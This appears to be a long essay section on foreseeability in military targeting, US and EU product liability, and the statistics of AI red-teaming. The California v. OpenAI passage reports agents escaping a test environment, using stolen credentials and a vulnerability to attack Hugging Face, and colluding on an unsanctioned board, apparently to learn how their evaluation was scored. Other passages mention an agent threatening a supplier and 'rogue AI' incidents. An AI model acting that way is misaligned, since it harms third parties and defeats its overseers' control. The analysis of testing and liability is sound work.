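One of the officers defended the practice by saying that verifying every junior militant would take too much time and manpower. A shortage of staff does affect what is feasible. But if analysts can catch fewer mistakes, a commander must expect more mistaken strikes, and striking a junior militant offers less military advantage to weigh against them.

A low error rate would not have made these strikes proportionate either. Two of the officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though the IDF deny making such assessments by category. Suppose each strike kills the person marked and five bystanders. At a 10% error rate, ten strikes would kill nine militants and 51 civilians, compared with ten militants and 50 civilians if the program made no errors. Most of the civilian deaths come from the decision to bomb homes, so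 improving the program would not prevent them.

### Information a commander could use

*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision in military intelligence requires a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods, the remaining uncertainties and other possible explanations, not just a conclusion with a percentage attached. A test report for a learned system could provide a similar evaluation.

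Error rates for the place and hour of the attack would probably help a commander most. Suppose a weapon made 25 errors in 5,000 test engagements, a rate of 0.5%, with 4 errors in 4,000 engagements by day and 21 in 1,000 at night. In 200 engagements, the chance of at least one wrong strike would be 18% by day and almost 99% at night. The overall rate alone gives a commander no reason to wait for morning, but knowing the day and night rates may create a legal duty to wait if the delay has few drawbacks.

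The report should also give the number of tests behind each rate. If only 50 of the night tests took place in a town, and one of them produced an error, the measured error rate is 2% but the upper confidence bound is about 9%. The commander should know about this gap before attacking a town at night, and more testing could narrow it.

Known failure conditions are useful even without a failure rate. A commander who knows that a system confuses covered lorries with missile launchers knows to find out whether there is a market nearby. The warning "Do not use in fog or smoke" would help much more than "performs poorly on low-contrast images", because soldiers can see fog and smoke.

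The third kind of help is a warning during the operation that the system has detected something unlike its test cases. Suppose the system flags 5% of its selections as unfamiliar, and these include 60% of its errors. Out of 200 selections, it would refer ten to a person, and the average number of wrong strikes among the other 190 would be 0.4 instead of one. Without a radio link, the weapon would have to hold fire on those ten by itself. Such warnings do not help with a civilian lorry that looks exactly like a military one.

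The commander also learns from the strikes themselves. Suppose the test report gave an error rate of one in 200, but three of the first 50 strikes hit civilian vehicles. If the reported rate were right, the chance of three or more errors would be about one in 500. Courts should not judge the original decision to attack by those errors. But the errors are part of the information available for the next decision, and a reasonable commander would stop and find out what had gone wrong.

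## Foreseeable harm in product liability

A commander has to foresee the effects of one attack at a known place and time, but a lawnmower manufacturer makes the important decisions, such as which photographs to use to train the mower's vision system, months or years before an accident in a garden its engineers have never seen. Even so, much of a manufacturer's liability in American courts depends on what it could have foreseen. Foreseeability plays a smaller part in the European Union's new directive.

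### Where foreseeability enters American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. Foreseeability affects whether a defendant owed the victim a duty of care, how far its liability extends, and whether a product's design was defective.

The best-known case on the duty of care is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. Bystanders injured by a lawnmower rarely face this problem, since any manufacturer can foresee that children and neighbours will walk across a lawn.

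A careless defendant does not have to pay for every consequence of the carelessness. The American Law Institute's summaries of the law, which many courts follow, limit liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old, who drops it and breaks a toe. Giving the child the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

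The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the two tests that Florida's courts use for defective designs. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product not reasonably safe. Neither test makes the manufacturer liable for every foreseeable accident. For example, a kitchen knife maker can foresee that some users will cut their fingers, but a blunt knife is not a reasonable alternative design.

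### The kind of harm and the way it happens

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove through a flimsy barrier into some roadworks. The car hit a worker and a kettle of liquid enamel heated to about 200 °C. The enamel splashed over the worker and set him on fire. He sued the contractor, and New York's highest court upheld the verdict for him. Nobody could have foreseen that sequence of events, but it was enough that the contractor could have foreseen a car entering the poorly protected site and injuring someone.

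An English case from 1964, *Doughty v. Turner*, had the opposite outcome. A worker knocked an asbestos cement lid into a vat of molten salt at 800 °C. Nobody knew that such heat would make the lid give off steam, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen burns from a splash as the lid fell in, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim.

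How specifically a court describes an accident can decide the case before anyone looks at the evidence. Both accidents can be described as "burns from a hot liquid", and under that description Doughty would probably have won. If the New York judges had asked whether an accident involving a seizure and a kettle of enamel was foreseeable, the roadworker would have lost.

The lawnmower accident can be described broadly, as "the blade cuts a foot", which every mower manufacturer can foresee, or narrowly, as "the camera mistakes a green boot in long grass for a clump of weeds", which probably none could. The American Law Institute's rule supports the broader description, because the danger of cutting feet is the reason for fitting a camera. It also excludes descriptions so broad ("somebody gets hurt") that every accident is foreseeable. If the mower's noise frightens a horse, which throws its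 rider, the rider cannot base a claim on the camera's weakness.

### An alternative design for a trained model

Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to propose a better design. For an ordinary mower, this might be a guard that covers more of the blade. A better design for a trained model is less clear, since an engineer cannot point to a faulty line and rewrite it. Claimants can seldom avoid this problem by alleging a manufacturing defect, meaning that one item differs from its intended design, because every mower of the same type contains an identical copy of the model.

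One candidate for a safer design is a retrained model. Retraining can produce models that have the same average accuracy but make different mistakes, as the experiment with 50 copies of an image network showed. A claimant's expert could train 50 versions of the mower's camera and would very probably find one that recognises the victim's green boot. If each version had an independent, even chance of recognising it, the chance that all 50 would miss it is about one in 10¹⁵. But the version that recognises the boot may miss red sandals, in which case it is not a safer design, because it would have saved this victim and injured someone else.

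The expert therefore needs to compare error rates over many feet. If the mower's camera misses 20 feet in 1,000 and the alternative misses 10 in another 1,000, the difference could still be due to chance. If they miss 200 and 100 in 10,000 each, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The claimant must also show that the alternative would probably have prevented this particular injury. A retrained model might recognise every foot the old one did, plus half of those it missed. Going by those rates alone, it would have had a 50% chance of preventing the accident, and a Florida claimant loses if the probabilities are evenly balanced. But if somebody has kept the mower's video of the accident, the expert can run the alternative model on it, a test that would be impossible with a human driver. If the model recognises the boot, the 50% figure matters much less.

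It is often easier to change the rest of the product than to change the model. The manufacturer could make the mower stop when the camera system detects even a slight sign of danger, though it would then stop more often for harmless objects such as garden gnomes. It could also add a bumper or prevent the mower from running on wet leaves. A court can assess these designs without knowing why the model failed to detect the boot.

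### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The cruise control had a limit of 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered severe injuries.

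The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor warned McGee of them, so the case was not mainly about a failure of recognition. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the claimants argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. At least the first two would have left the trained model unchanged.

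The facts about Autopilot's use helped the claimants. Tesla let drivers switch it on along roads like this one, even though the manual did not recommend using it there. The same was true in the fatal crash of 2016. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and putting the car briefly into park. One of the claimants' experts suggested disabling the steering function for a week after three lockouts. The claimants also pointed out that Cadillac already prevented drivers from using a similar system outside the conditions it was designed for.

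Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that people also ran the stop sign at the same junction without Autopilot. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sent the dispute to a jury, because an injury can have several causes and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, which was a foreseeable danger. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Tesla could have foreseen a dropped phone. On the claim over warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom held that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard the company's advertising. She dismissed the claims for manufacturing defects and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

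The order also applies a legal counterpart to distribution shift. A Tesla expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. American courts admit a re-enactment as evidence only if its conditions are substantially similar to those of the accident. Bloom excluded the daylight tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour. She admitted the night tests, in which they approached the side of a stationary vehicle at about 60. Because the rule compares a test with one accident rather than with the mix of situations a car will encounter, a test can satisfy it and still be useless for estimating an error rate. Three cars are also a small sample for a conclusion about every model on sale.

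In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million out of $129 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

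The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that none of the three technologies was customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there and be hit from behind. This is a serious objection to the braking proposal but a much weaker one to the block on unsuitable roads, since Tesla told drivers in its own manual not to use the system there.

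If the verdict against Tesla stands, it will show that a jury can find a design defective because the manufacturer should have foreseen the driver's behaviour, without deciding whether anyone could have predicted what a neural network would do.

### The argument that nobody is liable

Some lawyers and philosophers fear that learned systems will leave victims with nobody to sue. Andreas Matthias made a well-known moral version of the argument in 2004, about blame rather than compensation. The legal version has these steps:

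- A victim can get compensation only from someone who should have foreseen the harm.
- Learned systems sometimes act in ways that nobody could have foreseen.
- When they do, nobody should have foreseen the harm that results.
- The victim therefore gets no compensation.

The argument fails for a machine with one job and a few obvious dangers, because it uses two levels of description. Liability usually requires foresight only of the kind of harm, while the unforeseeable part of a learned system's behavior is usually how it causes the harm. No engineer could have foreseen the mistake about the green boot, but the victim only has to show that the engineers should have foreseen a cut foot.

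It is stronger for systems with many uses. A company that tests a bookkeeping agent may foresee wrong totals, but not that the agent will threaten a supplier over a late invoice. A court might well treat the threat as a new kind of harm. After the first widely reported case, however, other companies could hardly call such a threat unforeseeable. Warnings can also make a harm foreseeable, even before an accident. In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

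The first step is also too strong, because a victim may have a claim against a careless user, or under a law that does not require foresight of the accident.

Victims can still go without compensation, but often for reasons other than unforeseeability. A harm may be foreseeable even though no reasonable design would have prevented it, such as when a mower with a good camera and bumper still injures someone once in ten million hours. Or the victim may be unable to prove what happened. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered them. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. A victim who cannot afford such experts may lose a good case.

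### California v. OpenAI

The choice of description also matters in California's suit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

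California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim about conduct that endangers the public, rather than on product liability. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from them, restore money that people and organisations lost, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

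Bonta's complaint, which remains unproven, alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company ignored obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack.

Probably nobody could have predicted the message board, the 700 participants and the choice of Hugging Face as the target. But it is much easier to foresee that an agent might get out of its test environment and attack someone else's computers, especially for a company that, as the complaint notes, had warned of AI-fuelled cyberattacks for almost ten years. The complaint even uses the models' unpredictability as evidence, alleging that they "do not behave predictably". This is consistent, because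 a company can foresee that a model may escape if it is poorly contained, even if the company cannot predict when the model will try.

OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. If every lab has identified the challenge, that weakens any argument that the attack was unforeseeable, and better supports the argument that no lab yet knows how to train a model that never misbehaves. The case may therefore depend on whether OpenAI could have contained its models better. The claimants in *Benavides* similarly concentrated on safeguards around the trained system. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments. Testers may need to do this to find out what a model can do, but it makes a secure test environment more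 important.

### Liability without carelessness in Europe

Hugging Face could not have claimed under the European Union's new liability directive, because only natural persons can. An individual could claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A manufacturer is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service, which may be true of a model still being tested.

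Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. The 1985 directive still governs products already on the market. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, so a manufacturer is usually liable for a defective product even if it failed to foresee the accident. Foreseeability still helps courts decide whether the product was defective. They must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which raises the same issues of misuse as safety regulation does. They must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, such as another company's app for starting the mower from the office.

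Another factor is the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. For example, a mower might learn from its owner's corrections. If the owner keeps overruling false alarms beside a hedge, the mower could gradually stop reacting there and injure a neighbour who steps through. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the European Union directive, they cannot do so if the defect comes from software within their control, or from a missing update that was necessary for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm this causes, which is nearly the opposite of the argument that nobody is liable.

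Other rules deal with the problem of proof. Once claimants have presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as training records and test results. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. A mower that drives over a foot on an ordinary lawn would probably count as such a malfunction. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but a low average error rate may not be enough, because people may be entitled to expect a bumper that works when the camera fails. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind" that typically results from such a defect, so here too a claimant does not have to reconstruct exactly how the accident happened.

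A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or causal link is likely. This helps claimants most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact. It adds little in Ireland, where claimants in civil cases already have to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

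### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can still rely on ignorance only if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive contains a similar defence, and in 1997 the European Court of Justice held that this standard includes the most advanced knowledge, as long as it was accessible. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors knew no more than it did.

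The difficult case is one in which a manufacturer knows that its model fails in some conditions but does not know which ones. The closest precedents concern cracked bottles and infected blood. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a child injured by an exploding mineral water bottle. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the hairline crack. The court rejected this defence because the industry knew that some bottles had such cracks, even if nobody could tell which ones. An English judge reasoned similarly in 2001 about blood infected with hepatitis C. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood containing HIV that no available test could detect.

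Under the German and English reasoning, a manufacturer who knows that its camera misses some feet cannot use the defence merely because it did not know that the camera misses feet in green boots. The manufacturer could reply that all cracked bottles share one known flaw, while missing green boots and missing red sandals are separate flaws, each unknown until someone finds it. But the directive's wording favours the victim, because the defence applies only if the "defectiveness" was undiscoverable, and that word means the lack of expected safety, not its cause. If tests show that the camera misses too many feet, the manufacturer has discovered the defectiveness even if nobody can explain the misses.

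The number of tests needed to find a failure narrows the defence further. If the camera fails in one garden in 1,000, testers who visit 3,000 randomly chosen gardens have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. If it fails in one garden in ten million, they would have to visit 30 million for the same chance, and the manufacturer could reasonably argue that nobody could have found the problem. But a mower that fails so rarely may well be as safe as people are entitled to expect, in which case it is not defective and the manufacturer needs no defence.

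The defence therefore mainly covers types of failure that science has not yet described. Before 2013, for example, few people had reason to suspect that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. A manufacturer sued over such an attack on a camera from 2010 might have had a good defence, but it would have none for a camera sold today. The new directive also takes into account what is known while the manufacturer still controls the product. If researchers discover a new type of failure in 2028 and the manufacturer can still update its mowers, it probably cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew about the failure when it sold them.

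The defence may not be available in some countries. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive, and the new directive allows member states to keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific categories of product, and only if the exclusions are proportionate and justified by the public interest. A government could try to use this power for self-driving cars, arguing that manufacturers are better able than pedestrians to bear the cost of failures nobody foresaw.

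## What red-teaming can establish

Random tests seldom turn up a failure as specific as one triggered by a green boot in long grass, so developers also use red-teaming, a deliberate search by people or programs for inputs that make a system fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

### How testers search

When people do the searching, the developer gives them access to the system, a time limit and a description of what counts as a failure. They may be security specialists, chemists or ordinary customers. They try something, look at the result and use it to decide what to try next. A team testing the lawnmower might put boots of many colours on a dummy's foot, notice that the confidence score for detecting the foot drops with a green one, and then concentrate on green boots.

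An automated search goes through the same cycle much faster. One program produces inputs, the system responds, and a second program, the judge, decides whether each response is a failure. The first program can then produce more inputs like those that came closest to causing a failure. Developers of language models often use other language models for both jobs.

One missed boot disproves the claim that the camera never misses a foot. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". Testers produce examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to measure how common they are. The missed boot therefore doesn't show how often the camera will miss one in use. It may have been in long grass at dusk, conditions that one customer meets once in ten years and another meets every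 evening in October.

A search that finds no failure establishes only that these testers, with this much effort, did not find one. The rule of three requires randomly drawn cases, so if the testers chose their photographs themselves, a clean result gives no bound on the miss rate. That result may still be better evidence than a clean random test if the testers' photographs were harder than the ones customers' mowers will take, but someone has to show that they were harder.

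### How much a search misses

Researchers can measure how often a search misses a weakness only if they already know the weakness is there. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 online challenges to get past a language model's protections. Between them, the participants solved all 30, but 41% of people solved none. A developer who had hired only that 41% would have received no reports of a weakness, although every challenge had one. In the hardest challenge, about three attempts in 10,000 succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a tester who stopped after 1,000 would have a 74% chance of finding nothing.

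Participants who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation may explain only part of this difference, because participants chose their own methods and the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate. The researchers also began by labelling every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the label partly reflects persistence.

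Even the same searcher gets different results from one attempt to the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 automated attempts to break into one computer system with known flaws. One small AI model succeeded fully in 85% of its runs and another in 56%. The less successful model took 98 distinct paths in 100 runs, so it might be better at finding unknown flaws.

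With figures like these, an assessor can calculate how much a failed search lowers the chance that a system has the flaw. If that chance starts at 50%, one failed search by the 85% model lowers it to 13%, and one by the 56% model lowers it to 31%. But the calculation needs the searcher's success rate, which is unknown for flaws that have not yet been found.

Developers can estimate what share of flaws red-teamers find by planting some and counting how many the testers catch, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. They can also compare two teams that work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the failures on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the failures there are, the total is 30, and the two teams together have found 25. The true total is probably higher,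 because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

### When a success rate means something

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this rate is an estimate of some quantity, which testers must specify by defining what counts as a failure, which population of attacks they are sampling from, and under what conditions the attackers work. The testers must then actually measure that quantity.

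In one published comparison, one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The higher figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request and the lower one from a single response, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more effective. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one.

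Another published test included ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the model provider's policy and found that answering was clearly a violation for one request, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. A high attack success rate on those requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

The judge also makes mistakes. If α is the true failure rate, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

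(share of real failures the judge detects) × α + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

If a model fails once in 1,000 responses, and a judge detects 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Running more trials would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. People can remove the false alarms by checking each flagged response by hand, but they would still miss the failures the judge overlooked.

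### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

There is a surprisingly simple way to estimate how often failures of an unknown kind will occur, provided the trials are random. Suppose testers run the lawnmower through 2,000 randomly drawn garden situations and record 52 failures. Eight kinds of failure account for 40 of them, each occurring more than once. The other 12 failures are all of different kinds, each occurring exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial will show a kind of failure not yet seen is

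12 / 2,000 = 0.6%.

This is because a trial picked at random from the 2,000 can stand in for the next trial. It shows a kind of failure absent from the other 1,999 only if that kind is one of the 12 that occurred once. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of trials showing a kind that occurs exactly once in n trials is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected chance that the next trial shows an unseen kind is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. For rare kinds the two are almost equal.

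I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.618 divided by the number of trials, whatever the mix of cases. With 2,000 trials, the typical error could be as high as 1.8 percentage points, three times the estimate itself. But when most trials show no failure, as here, a common approximation puts the typical error nearer 0.2 points.

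This is useful to a regulator, because an assurance that every problem found was fixed doesn't show how much the testers missed. If the engineers fix all 20 known kinds of failure without causing new ones, the failure rate should fall from 2.6% to about 0.6%.

The estimate depends on how the testers sort failures into kinds. If they treat each of the 52 misses as its own kind, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 2.6%, the entire failure rate. If they group all 52 as "the camera missed a foot", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. Courts face much the same choice when they decide how specifically to describe an accident.

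Red teams usually can't use the estimate, because it assumes independent draws from one fixed mix of inputs, and testers choose their inputs based on earlier results. A tester who finds the green boot and spends a week on green boots will record hundreds of failures of one kind and hardly any kinds that occur only once, so the estimate will be close to zero. A tester who earns a bonus for each new kind will move on after every discovery. If that tester finds 60 kinds in 2,000 trials, each seen once, the estimate will be 3%. Both could be testing the same mower, with estimates that differ only because of the testers' habits, and neither estimate predicts what will happen in customers' gardens.

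An automated search is an exception if it draws its inputs independently from a fixed generator. The estimate then applies to further inputs from that generator, but these may be very unlike the inputs that customers or attackers will provide.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A language model can pass a test with 1,000 queries and still misbehave when people send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures before any occur. They measured the probability that a query would produce a bad response, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad response, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

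The method extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in the test to larger numbers of queries. It converts each query's elicitation probability, p, to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to forecast record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ forms a roughly straight line when plotted against ψ.

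For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a bad response, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000, even though testers who sampled each of the 1,000 test queries once would very probably have seen no bad response.

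Jones and colleagues checked forecasts of this kind against much larger sets of queries. Most of the queries were requests to Claude models from 2024 for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts for the riskiest query were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler statistical method.

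That accuracy is impressive for events that had not yet happened, but a legal limit would need more precision. If a forecast of one in 1,000 may be wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different answer. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful output, because that takes much less computation than checking every possible wording. A smaller experiment that used repeated sampling also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

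The most important assumption is that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that customers may start using it for new purposes. The method accounts for an increase in the number of queries but not for a change in their mix, so a larger test would improve the forecast without revealing attacks that people have yet to devise. No one has checked such forecasts at a scale of billions of queries, which would require generating that many.

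### What a finding does to the developer's position

Before anyone found the problem with green boots, the lawnmower's manufacturer could dispute whether a reasonable engineer would have thought of it. Once its own testers have reported the problem, an injury to someone in green boots is foreseeable even under the narrowest description of the accident. In Europe, the report would also defeat the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

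A manufacturer that knows about a danger may have a duty to fix the mower, warn customers, restrict its use or delay the sale. If it files the red team's report and does nothing, it is in a much worse position than if it had never received the report. How much it must do depends partly on how often the failure will occur, which a red team's finding does not show. A sensible next step is therefore to photograph a few hundred randomly chosen green boots on real lawns and measure the miss rate.

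Recent cases against Meta show how internal findings can become evidence. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety. The court ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) describes an internal report from July 2020 that listed weaknesses in Instagram's child safety. The piece also cites emails indicating that Meta left Instagram without safeguards it already had on Facebook because they might slow Instagram's growth.

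Jurors in New Mexico also learned of red-team results for an unreleased Meta product. Axios summarised the results in its headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Red-teaming is meant to find such problems before release, but the results still ended up in court.

### Does liability discourage testing?

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the AI companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They expect company lawyers to press for less candour. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, similarly concludes from the Meta verdicts that researchers' work "can become a liability". A company may therefore prefer not to know about possible harms. Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids,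 former engineer testifies*, reports that a former Meta engineering director testified at another trial, in August 2026, that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13.

Ignorance of a danger is a poor defence to an ordinary claim for compensation, because courts also ask what the company should have known. Testing prevents accidents and the lawsuits that follow. But American juries can add punitive damages if a company knew of a danger and sold the product anyway, so ignorance may help a company avoid those damages.

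The incentive is strongest for failures that are hard to fix. Suppose a company's red team finds 500 failures in a chatbot, and the company fixes 450 and releases the chatbot with a list of the remaining 50 in its files. A competitor that never looked releases a chatbot with all 500 failures and no list. The first chatbot is safer, but a victim's lawyer would much rather have the first company's files. That company can answer that it looked hard, fixed most of what it found and had good reasons for releasing the chatbot with the rest unfixed. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to use an argument like this, but a jury that sees only the entry describing the victim's injury may not be persuaded.

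American law already deals with a similar problem for repairs. Federal courts do not admit improvements made after an accident as proof that the earlier product was defective, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. The rule does not protect tests done before the accident. Extending it to those tests would encourage testing, but it would also exclude the best evidence against a company that found a danger and ignored it. It would be better to protect only findings that the company acted on promptly, although courts would then have to decide what counts as prompt.

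California's suit against OpenAI shows that disclosure and silence can both be used against a company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents as evidence. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about.

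*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House ordered leading AI companies to immediately disclose any known incidents of "rogue AI". The order followed two incidents that Anthropic had apparently discovered only by reviewing its agents' logs. Unless the law also requires companies to check their logs, a company that does not read them can comply with a duty to disclose known incidents and still miss incidents like these.

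### Compulsory testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to red-team their models. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models that can perform many different tasks. They must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. They are separate from the rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

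The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with the Act's mandatory duties. Companies that sign it must have independent outside evaluators test each model, unless it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Negotiators had discussed dropping this requirement, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Before releasing a model, signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, including the outside evaluations.

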